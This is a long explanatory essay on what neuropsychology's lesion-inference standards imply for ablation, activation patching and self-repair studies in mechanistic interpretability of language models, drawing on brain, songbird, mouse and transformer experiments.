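# What Neuropsychology's Standards of Inference Imply for Mechanistic Interpretability

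## Inferring function from damage, in brains and in networks

Neuropsychology is the study of how brain damage changes thought and behaviour. Its cognitive branch, which took shape in the 1960s, uses those changes as evidence about how healthy minds work. When an injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two abilities probably rely on partly different mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to explain what artificial neural networks do by looking inside them. One of their most common experiments is to disable part of a network and see what fails. Brain scientists have had more than a century to learn how such experiments can lead to wrong conclusions.

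### One patient and three assumptions

The field's best-known patient is Henry Molaison, called H.M. in the literature. He had had epileptic seizures since the age of ten, and drugs did not control them. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of Molaison's temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. Tests showed no loss of reasoning or perception, according to the review *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*. He could still repeat six digits forward and five backward, so his short-term memory was intact.

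Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported on nine patients who had operations of this kind. Lasting memory loss appeared whenever the removal went far enough back to damage the hippocampus, and it was particularly severe in two patients whose surgery had reached 8 centimetres behind the tip of the lobe. This was surprising because most researchers had followed Karl Lashley, whose work suggested that memory loss depends more on how much cortex is damaged than on where the damage is, as *A little history goes a long way* describes.

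Suppose that a healthy brain has a component that it needs to form lasting memories but not to hold a few digits in mind. Removing that component should leave a person who can repeat digits but cannot learn the day's events. Molaison showed this pattern, which supports the hypothesis but does not prove it. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes this step from deficits to normal function as inference to the best explanation, the ordinary kind of reasoning in empirical science, which holds only until someone finds a better explanation.

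The strength of the inference then depends on the rival explanations. In the leading model of the 1960s, information passed through short-term memory on its way into long-term memory. That model explains Molaison's case well if the surgeon removed the later stage and left the earlier one. Opinion turned against it only when another patient showed the reverse pattern, which made a double dissociation. The anatomy was also less certain than it seemed. Scoville and Milner thought the surgery had probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, but post-mortem work published in 2014 showed that about half of Molaison's hippocampal tissue had survived. It also revealed an unexpected lesion in the prefrontal cortex.

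Davies lists three assumptions behind arguments of this kind. One is modularity, the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, like the separate units of a stereo system. The components can interact, but if every task drew equally on all of them, we could not trace a selective loss like Molaison's to a particular component.

Subtractivity, which the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza calls transparency, is the assumption that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it", as Max Coltheart puts it. Damage may remove or impair components, but the undamaged ones work as before, as far as the damage allows. Without this assumption, Molaison's test scores might reflect a brain that had rebuilt itself after surgery and provide little evidence about the brain he had before. A patient can learn a workaround without violating the assumption, because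 the workaround may only use intact components in a new way.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people share one architecture, though its parts may work better in some people than in others. Under this assumption, a finding about Molaison can count as a finding about human memory. It also explains why neuropsychologists so often study patients one at a time. Caramazza argued that averaging a group of patients makes sense only if their injuries are identical in every way that matters to the theory, and nobody can assume that in advance. So each patient provides separate evidence about the architecture that all of them had before their injuries. None of the three assumptions automatically holds for artificial networks.

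### What a transformer is made of

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

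$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input tokens, $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the two parts of layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after that layer's attention part has added its output. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

Transformers are convenient for knock-out experiments because each component adds one term to a sum, and a researcher can delete that term or replace it with another. But the later terms depend on the earlier ones. If a researcher deletes a term in layer 3, every later component may compute something different, so the effect on the output reflects these changes as well as the missing term.

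The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the current position with the positions available to it, gives each a weight, and copies a weighted mix of their information to the current position. The feed-forward layer (MLP in the formula) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the two multiplications are the network's neurons.

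Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore moved to studying features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent something, such as a topic or an intention to refuse. One popular explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

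Components that work together on a task form a circuit. The standard example is the circuit for induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the token that previously followed B, which is C, and predicts it.

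### Four techniques and their counterparts

Ablation is the counterpart of the lesion. The researcher replaces a component's activation or weights with zero, an average or another input's value, and measures how much performance drops. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five language models of about a billion parameters each and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to attention and damage to feed-forward layers produced different mixtures of symptoms. Roll and colleagues treat these profiles as the results of a stress test and say explicitly that they don't describe what each component normally does.

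A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect information in a network's activations. Probing corresponds to decoding in neuroscience, where researchers train a classifier to tell from recorded brain activity what a person is looking at. Both methods are attractive because they detect information without disturbing the system, but this is also their weakness. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) contrasts recorded activity, which shows which regions take part in a task, with lesions, which show which regions are necessary for it.

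Steering resembles electrical stimulation of the brain. The researcher adds a chosen direction to a network's activations as it runs and checks whether its behaviour changes, for instance whether it refuses more often. Neuroscientists have similarly used small currents to show that face-selective regions play a causal role in seeing faces.

An attribution graph is closest to a single-patient study, because it covers one prompt in great detail. With Circuit Tracer, the researcher replaces the feed-forward layers with an approximation built from sparse features, holds the attention patterns fixed, and calculates how strongly each active feature influenced each later feature and the output. The graph therefore describes a simplified copy of the network, and it may cover only part of what the original does.

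### A ladder of claims

These techniques support claims of very different strength, and ordinary words like "represents" or "controls" blur them. It helps to keep six claims apart.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe can read it from the activations | Whether anything later in the network depends on it |
| The information is used | Changing that information alone changes later activations or the output as predicted | Whether the behaviour would survive without it |
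| The component is necessary | Ablating it degrades the behaviour | Whether it does this job or props up performance in general |
| The component is sufficient | It reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated | Whether the full network works the same way |
| The component plays a specific role | Predictions from a stated operation hold, including predictions about what should not change | How the role depends on other components |
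| The component belongs to an organised mechanism | Interventions on several components reveal how their roles depend on one another | Whether the same organisation holds for other inputs and models |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the lower part of the ladder with refusal. If a probe on some layer accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there. The layer may still not compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both this layer and the refusal. If editing the layer's activations also changes how often the model refuses, that shows a causal effect, but only for the edits and prompts tested. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round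 a model's safety training).

An effect can also be real but unrelated to the information in question. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives the example of a component that matters for producing fluent text of any kind. Ablating it would impair almost any task, including the one being studied. The paper proposes using a control that targets the particular variable under test, since checking only whether something changed is too weak.

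The middle rungs are not strictly cumulative. If two heads do the same job, each may be sufficient and neither necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Even together, the lower claims do not establish a component's role. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to an attention head merely because the task needs it, a probe can read the variable from it, and the damage from ablating it can be undone.

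Induction heads illustrate the progression from a claim of necessity to the strongest kind of claim, a description of an organised mechanism. "Ablating this head hurts the model's ability to learn from context" is a claim of necessity. "This head finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one" states the head's role. A description of the mechanism adds that the head can do this only because an earlier head has marked each position with the token before it, so a researcher can also test the explanation by intervening on the earlier head.

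### Proposals to import standards from neuroscience

Three groups have argued that interpretability should borrow its standards from brain science. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that researchers often stop once they have found a component with a causal effect and call it a mechanism. Their example is factual recall, where researchers had located layers that carry facts, but intervening on those layers edited the facts less effectively than the localization results suggested.

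Vilas and colleagues want an explanation to cover four levels. For factual recall, a researcher would define the capacity (given "France" and "capital", produce "Paris"), spell out an algorithm for it, name the basic operations it needs, such as looking up a stored value by its key, and show which parts of the network carry them out. They also ask for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would very probably fail. The predictions should differ from those for an untrained network, and the mechanism should hold across subject areas, random initialisations and model sizes.

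The multilevel proposal of He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) is based on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. In their example, a cash register adds numbers (the computational level), using decimal digits with carrying (the algorithmic level), by means of gears or silicon (the implementation level). He and colleagues ask researchers to state which level each study's main claim concerns, and to characterise a behaviour properly before looking for its circuit. Before looking for a deception circuit, for instance, researchers would have to define what lying would mean for an AI system. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but it constrains less than a severe test does, because a study can declare its level and still draw the wrong conclusion at that level.

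Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come closest to the ladder. Three of their principles mark steps on it:

- **Present or used.** People's brains carry decodable information about the category of a seen object across much of the visual system, but only some of it predicts how they categorise the object. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to remove or change the information selectively and check that later computation changes as expected.
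- **Causally relevant or playing a known role.** When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, singing breaks down at once. After permanent damage to the region, the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect overstated what the region itself contributes. Researchers should therefore state the operation they suspect and predict where, when and on what the intervention should act.
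- **Role or organisation.** In mice preparing a movement, silencing a planning area in one hemisphere disturbed its activity only briefly. With both hemispheres silenced, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Only the comparison revealed that the two sides are partly redundant and that one can restore the other.

The remaining principles concern what a researcher decides before seeking stronger evidence and checks afterwards. Every result depends on the method of measurement. For example, activation patching, which swaps activations between inputs, can give different answers depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input. The choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, is a hypothesis that evidence at neighbouring levels can overturn. A researcher should also look for what stays the same across conditions and use it to reconsider the choice of unit. SAEs trained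 from different random starts, for example, may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. Hu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of these steps, so two teams could follow every principle and still disagree about whether an experiment has established a unit's role.

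## What a deficit after ablation shows

In the simplest argument from damage, a researcher ablates a component, sees the network get worse at a task, and concludes that the component performs the task. This conclusion moves from necessity to role on the ladder of claims. Even the evidence for necessity may be weak, because the size of the deficit depends partly on what the researcher puts in the component's place. The replacement can also push later components into states they never reached in training, disrupt computations that do not depend on the ablated component, or damage the network so broadly that it gets worse at every task.

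### What goes in the gap

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the ablation effect as

$$\Delta(\mathcal{M}, A) = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the full network, $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus A}$ is the same network with component $A$ ablated, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the average loss on the task (higher is worse). They measure loss against the full network's own predictions, so $\Delta$ captures how far the ablation moves the network from its usual behaviour.

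The formula doesn't specify how to remove $A$. Later layers still need a number as input, so the researcher has to supply one. Suppose a component outputs 10, 13 or 19, each on a third of the prompts, and the rest of the network passes this number unchanged to the output. Let the loss be the absolute difference between the original output and the output after ablation.

| Replacement | What the component outputs instead | In the example | Measured effect |
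|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every prompt | 0 | 14 |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 14 | 3.33 |
| Resampled | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | 10, 13 or 19 | 4 |
| Optimal | The constant that makes the average loss smallest | 13 | 3 |

None of these replacements depends on the current prompt, so each removes all the information the component carried about it, yet the measured effect ranges from 3 to 14. Li and Janson explain such gaps by splitting the damage into deletion, which is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers false information. Those layers may then treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In the example, the constant 13 deletes all the information and has an effect of 3, so any effect above 3 comes from spoofing. In general,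 any effect above that of the best constant comes from spoofing, because a replacement drawn independently of the prompt is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture cannot be lower than that of the best constant.

The gap can be large in a real network. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation, so most of the effect measured by zero ablation was spoofing.

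Optimal ablation requires a separate search for the best constant for each task, and even the best constant may give later layers slightly misleading input. When a component outputs the same value on every prompt, mean and optimal ablation both give an effect of zero, even if later layers depend heavily on that value. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence. The right replacement depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the component conveys about each prompt or everything it supplies.

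Researchers also cannot assume that fixing a unit at its mean activation does less damage than fixing it at zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that it did more damage in image classifiers. If a unit is inactive on most images, zero is a normal value for it, unlike its mean.

### States the network never met in training

Activation patching raises the same problem in another form. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the network answers "Paris" again, the component carries information that matters for the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds heavy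 random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", and the other replaces it with a similar phrase, "The Colosseum".

The choice between adding noise and swapping phrases changed which components looked important. With noise, the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak around layer 16, the sort of result that had led researchers to locate factual recall there. With swapped phrases, the peak was barely visible. Across settings, it was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the more concentrated pattern.

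Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks parts of the network unrelated to the missing fact. On the task with Mary and John, certain heads find the correct name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, they gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they worked normally except that the two names had changed places. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them fully recovered the network's preference for the correct name after a swap, but recovered only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and extend the concern to ablation, which can also create activations unlike any in training.

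The measure of performance also affects which heads an experiment detects. Some heads push against the correct answer, so restoring them should lower its probability. But if corruption has already reduced that probability to 0.03, it can fall by at most 0.03, and the head goes unnoticed. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the gap between the network's raw scores for the correct and the incorrect answer. This measure also helps distinguish specific effects from general damage, because a head that raises the scores of all names equally leaves the gap unchanged.

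*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain why a successful patch should not count as a successful ablation. Patching shifts the contrast between two inputs, while deleting weights removes a component's level of output. The paper concludes that a positive patching result is not, by itself, evidence that the network needs the component.

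### Damage at a distance

Even if the replacement is harmless in itself, the deficit may arise in another component that could work normally if its surroundings had not suddenly changed. The clearest evidence comes from the songbird experiments behind Hu and colleagues' warning about causal roles.

An adult zebra finch sings one learned song. A brain region called Nif sends excitatory input to another region, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a neuron-silencing drug into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degenerated into something like the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif had no effect. On this evidence alone, Nif looks essential for producing the song.

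The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds. These birds did not sing for the next two days, so practice cannot explain why their songs resembled their earlier ones when they started singing again.

To see what happened during the missing days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the region, spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded, but the songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third day, the remaining difference in HVC's activity during song was no larger than ordinary drift in the recordings. HVC's activity changed more at first in birds that had lost more of Nif.

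A simulation suggested a plausible mechanism. Without input from Nif, many of the simulated HVC neurons did not reach their firing threshold, and the chain of activity that produces the song broke off. When the neurons gradually became easier to excite, the chain ran again. Rats showed a similar discrepancy. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined their learned skill of pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before.

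Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish permissive from instructive regions. A permissive region must be active for a behaviour to occur but contributes no information to it, while an instructive region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Later work supports the view that Nif is permissive. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) destroyed Nif and two other sources of input to HVC one after another in the same birds, and the song deteriorated only temporarily.

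Ablation in a network resembles the drug injection more than the permanent damage. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, so nothing readjusts over the following days. (In self-repair, later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, but within the same run.) Every ablation deficit is therefore immediate, and the inference can fail as it did for Nif.

Network researchers cannot wait for recovery, but they can use mean ablation, a test that Otchy and colleagues lacked. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. If zero ablation destroys a behaviour and mean ablation leaves it intact, the component was probably permissive for that behaviour.

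### Broad damage that looks specific

General damage, such as an inability to produce fluent text, can be mistaken for the loss of a specific ability. Two recent studies that borrow directly from neuroscience show how hard this is to rule out.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language-selective units with a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every unit's activation after each layer. They then used a standard statistical test to pick the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words, and called these the model's "language network". Counted this way, an eight-billion-parameter model has about 131,000 units in total, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

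Ablating the top 1% of units lowered the average score across ten models and three language benchmarks from about 73 to 45, while ablating equally many randomly chosen units lowered it only to about 71. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one model repeated "fool" over and over after the top units were ablated, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after the random ablation.

The comparison with random units shows that the selected units matter far more than most others, but not that they matter for language in particular, since units that support any processing of text would pass the same test. In people, damage to the language areas is informative because it often leaves arithmetic and social reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models offer no such contrast. A language model receives every task as text, so it cannot perform any of them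 without its language units.

They also looked for units specialised for reasoning by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic, and reported such specialisation in three of ten models. For thinking about other people's beliefs, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, using only ten of each, and reported specialisation in four of ten.

The remaining models show why a random control is needed. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the "reasoning" units cut the score on a mathematics benchmark from 49% to 40%, and removing random units cut it to 39%. Without the random control, the first drop would have looked like evidence of a reasoning network. In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating either the "social" units or random ones cut scores on false-belief questions from 51% to 18%, while scores on true-belief questions rose from 86% to at least 97%. Each question offered two answers,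 so the damage had probably changed which kind of answer the model favoured, though testing only false beliefs would have suggested that the model had lost an ability.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), Cui, Sun and colleagues asked which parts of a model help it predict human brain activity. They used recordings from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who listened to *The Little Prince*. In six multilingual models, they identified a "core" group of weights important for all three languages and other groups important mainly for one. They then zeroed the top 1% of weights in each group.

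Removing the core weights reduced the models' ability to predict brain activity by 60% on average, but it also made them far worse at predicting text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave equal probability to each of 150,000 possible tokens would score only 150,000. Cui and colleagues concede that this general collapse may partly explain the weaker brain predictions.

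They offer two reasons to doubt that the collapse explains everything: random ablation served as a control, and the losses were concentrated in the brain's language areas. Neither reason is strong. Random ablation controls for the number of weights removed, but it would control for the collapse only if it crippled the model equally. And because the intact models had predicted the language areas best, any general failure would cause the largest losses there.

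Removing the weights specific to one language gives better evidence. The models still worked, and their predictions of brain activity weakened most for native speakers of that language. The effects were smaller, and those for English and French overlapped, but general collapse cannot easily explain a loss that depends on which language's weights were removed.

### Selective units that prove unimportant

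AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by what they respond to and then tested them by ablation. An older debate about image classifiers shows why the second step is necessary. Researchers had long singled out units that respond to one kind of object, often assuming that such units do important work. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

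where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class of images that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from ablating it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a larger network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Many highly selective units could be ablated with almost no loss of performance.

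A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), appeared within months. It confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it can badly damage accuracy on a few of them. For instance, removing a unit that responded to beds greatly impaired the recognition of bed-related scenes.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that selectivity and importance were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, even when importance was measured as the largest drop in performance on any single class after ablating a unit. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for all classes.

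Removing units one at a time may also miss functions that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that an experiment removing many units together had suggested selectivity is useful after all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also notes that the network learned its weights with the ablated unit in place. Ablation therefore shows what happens when the unit suddenly disappears, but leaves open whether a network needs such a unit at all.

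To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos raised or lowered selectivity during training by adding a term for it to the training objective. A network trained this way is more like a brain that has had time to adapt. In follow-up work, more selective networks were more robust to deliberately misleading images, and less selective ones were more robust to natural distortions. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) cautions that these experiments used networks of at most 18 layers and a reduced set of images.

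### Controls for a deficit claim

A deficit claim needs a comparison with random ablations of the same size. In a 2026 study of Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model, one group of heads initially seemed to have 4.8 to 6.4 times the effect of another, but the difference came from the number of heads in each group. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) therefore compares each group with 30 random sets of equal size, enough to show how much random effects vary. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three sets per model. In nine of their ten models, randomly ablating 1% of units lowered language benchmark scores by less than three points, but in Gemma-2B it lowered them by more than nine, perhaps because one set included units the model depends on heavily. The random sets should also come from the same layers as the candidates, because damage to an early layer passes through more of the network.

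Control tasks help test whether a deficit is specific to the target task. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) keeps a head as a candidate only if ablating it hurts the target task more than it hurts three matched control conditions. This excludes heads that only help with text in general, provided the control conditions are about as difficult and as sensitive to damage as the target task.

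Researchers can also damage a component by degrees. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* multiplies a head's output by $(1-\beta)$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves the head unchanged and $\beta = 1$ removes it. If the component serves the target task specifically, performance on that task should start to fall while the rest of the network still works. If performance on all tasks declines together, general damage is the better explanation. Small values of $\beta$ also keep activations closer to their normal range. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) combines graded damage with matched random controls and alternative rankings of the heads, in 13 ablation conditions on a model of gene activity.

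When an ablation harms the network as a whole, the fairest comparison is with another network that is equally impaired. Cui and colleagues recommend this control for their own result. Suppose removing a candidate set of components raises the loss on ordinary text by 10%. The researcher then removes random components from a second copy of the network until its loss has also risen by 10%, and compares the two on the target task. Worse overall performance alone cannot explain a larger deficit in the first network. However, networks with equal loss may be damaged in different ways, as when one has lost its grammar and the other its knowledge of facts. It helps to repeat the comparison with several random sets.

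Finally, the deficit should persist when the researcher changes the replacement value. Resampled, mean and optimal ablation all remove the same information about the prompt, so a deficit that appears with all three is unlikely to be an artefact of one unusual value. If the deficit appears only with zeros, the later layers may simply depend on the component's usual level of output, and the researcher has no evidence yet that the component computes anything for the task.

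## Why an ablation without effect shows little

A component may matter for a task even if ablating it leaves performance unchanged, although researchers also conclude from such results that it does not. Another part may do the same job, or the rest of the system may make up for the loss. Both happen in brains, and both happen in language models within a single run.

### Spare routes in the brain

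A person can lift a cup with either hand, so if someone with an injured right hand still lifts cups, that doesn't show they never used the right hand to do it. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when several structures can each support the same function. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses degeneracy to explain why two lesions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The paper reserves the word "redundancy" for inefficiency, such as using both hands to lift one cup, but writers on neural networks usually use the word for both.

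Whether a part is spare also depends on the task. Someone who has lost the use of one hand can lift a cup but will struggle to tie shoelaces. Similarly, a lesion with no effect on one test may have a large effect on another.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested how far lesion evidence can mislead. They simulated damage to the network that connects the thalamus and the cortex, and measured how much activity fell across it. Each of the standard inferences, applied to these results, would readily have led a researcher to assign functions to the wrong structures. Young and colleagues argued that inferring function from lesions requires knowing how the regions are connected, but that this knowledge is not enough on its own. A more formal method did identify which structures contributed to which functions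 in a much simpler network.

Hu and colleagues use a 2016 mouse experiment to separate role from organisation. Activity in the planning area, which carries information about the coming movement, recovered after the experimenters silenced one side of the brain, but not after they silenced both. They also cut the fibres joining the hemispheres and found that each side could maintain the activity alone. A researcher who had silenced only one side might have decided that the activity was unimportant, since the mouse could lose some of it and still keep its choice.

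A follow-up study showed that having two copies of the information does not guarantee recovery. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and lick left or right to report it. After brief silencing of one hemisphere, the mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials, compared with 83.9% normally. This small average drop concealed large differences between animals. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its information about the choice while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the information in the right, and neither recovered it.

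In both kinds of mice, both hemispheres encoded the choice. The mice differed in whether a disturbance in one hemisphere could spread to the other, which depended partly on the task. The left hemisphere dominated in some of the mice that felt the pole with their right whiskers. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere could dominate instead. Similarly, finding the same information in two attention heads of a network does not show that one can compensate for losing the other. If the second head gets the information from the first, ablating the first also disrupts the second.

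### Compensation within a single run

A network with fixed weights cannot relearn a lost ability the way stroke patients often do. If it still performs well after an ablation, whatever compensates was already in the weights. The mice are a better comparison than stroke patients because they recovered within one trial. But the silenced hemisphere in the mice became active again with help from the other, whereas an ablated component stays ablated for the whole run, and only components after it can respond.

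Researchers first noticed such compensation in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over part of the work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then looked for the same thing in a model with seven billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

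- The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, leaving out anything that later layers do with it.
- The **total effect** is how much that score changes when the researcher ablates the layer and lets the change pass through the rest of the network.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly related.

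To find out why, they ablated one attention layer and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, ablating layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though they note that the compensation is only partial.

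The effect is more surprising because McGrath and colleagues used a model trained without dropout. Dropout, which is used to train many networks, switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for backups.

The usual name for this compensation is now self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures it for a single attention head with a formula from earlier work:

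$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{DE}_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit difference after the ablation and $\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.5. Later components have then made up 1.5. If they had made up the full 2, the ablation would have shown no effect at all, even though the head was contributing as much as before.

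The same paper tracked one name-copying head as the model trained further on sentences of this kind. Self-repair for that head grew steadily and then changed abruptly. This is an early result for one head, but it suggests that a null result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

The earlier paper, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), found that the amount of self-repair varies from input to input and has more than one source. A later paper calls it the most systematic study of the subject. Part of the self-repair comes from rescaling, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing its output. If removing a head makes the stream 10% smaller, this division increases the contribution of everything that remains by about 11%. Another part comes from late neurons that normally counteract the head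 and do so less when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component before it, and that the ablation removes what they were counteracting.

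They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated true from false. Instead of simply ablating these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their signal by degrees. They call the setting the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a core neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between its values for the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value for the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later component $r$ supported the correct answer. The results fitted a straight line:

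$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's support for the correct answer when the core signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its support depends on that signal. A component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes $1 - 3 = -2$ in the normal network, so it opposes the correct answer. When the researcher removes the core signal, its contribution becomes $+1$. The component's response to the core signal has not changed, although it looks like a backup that has switched on.

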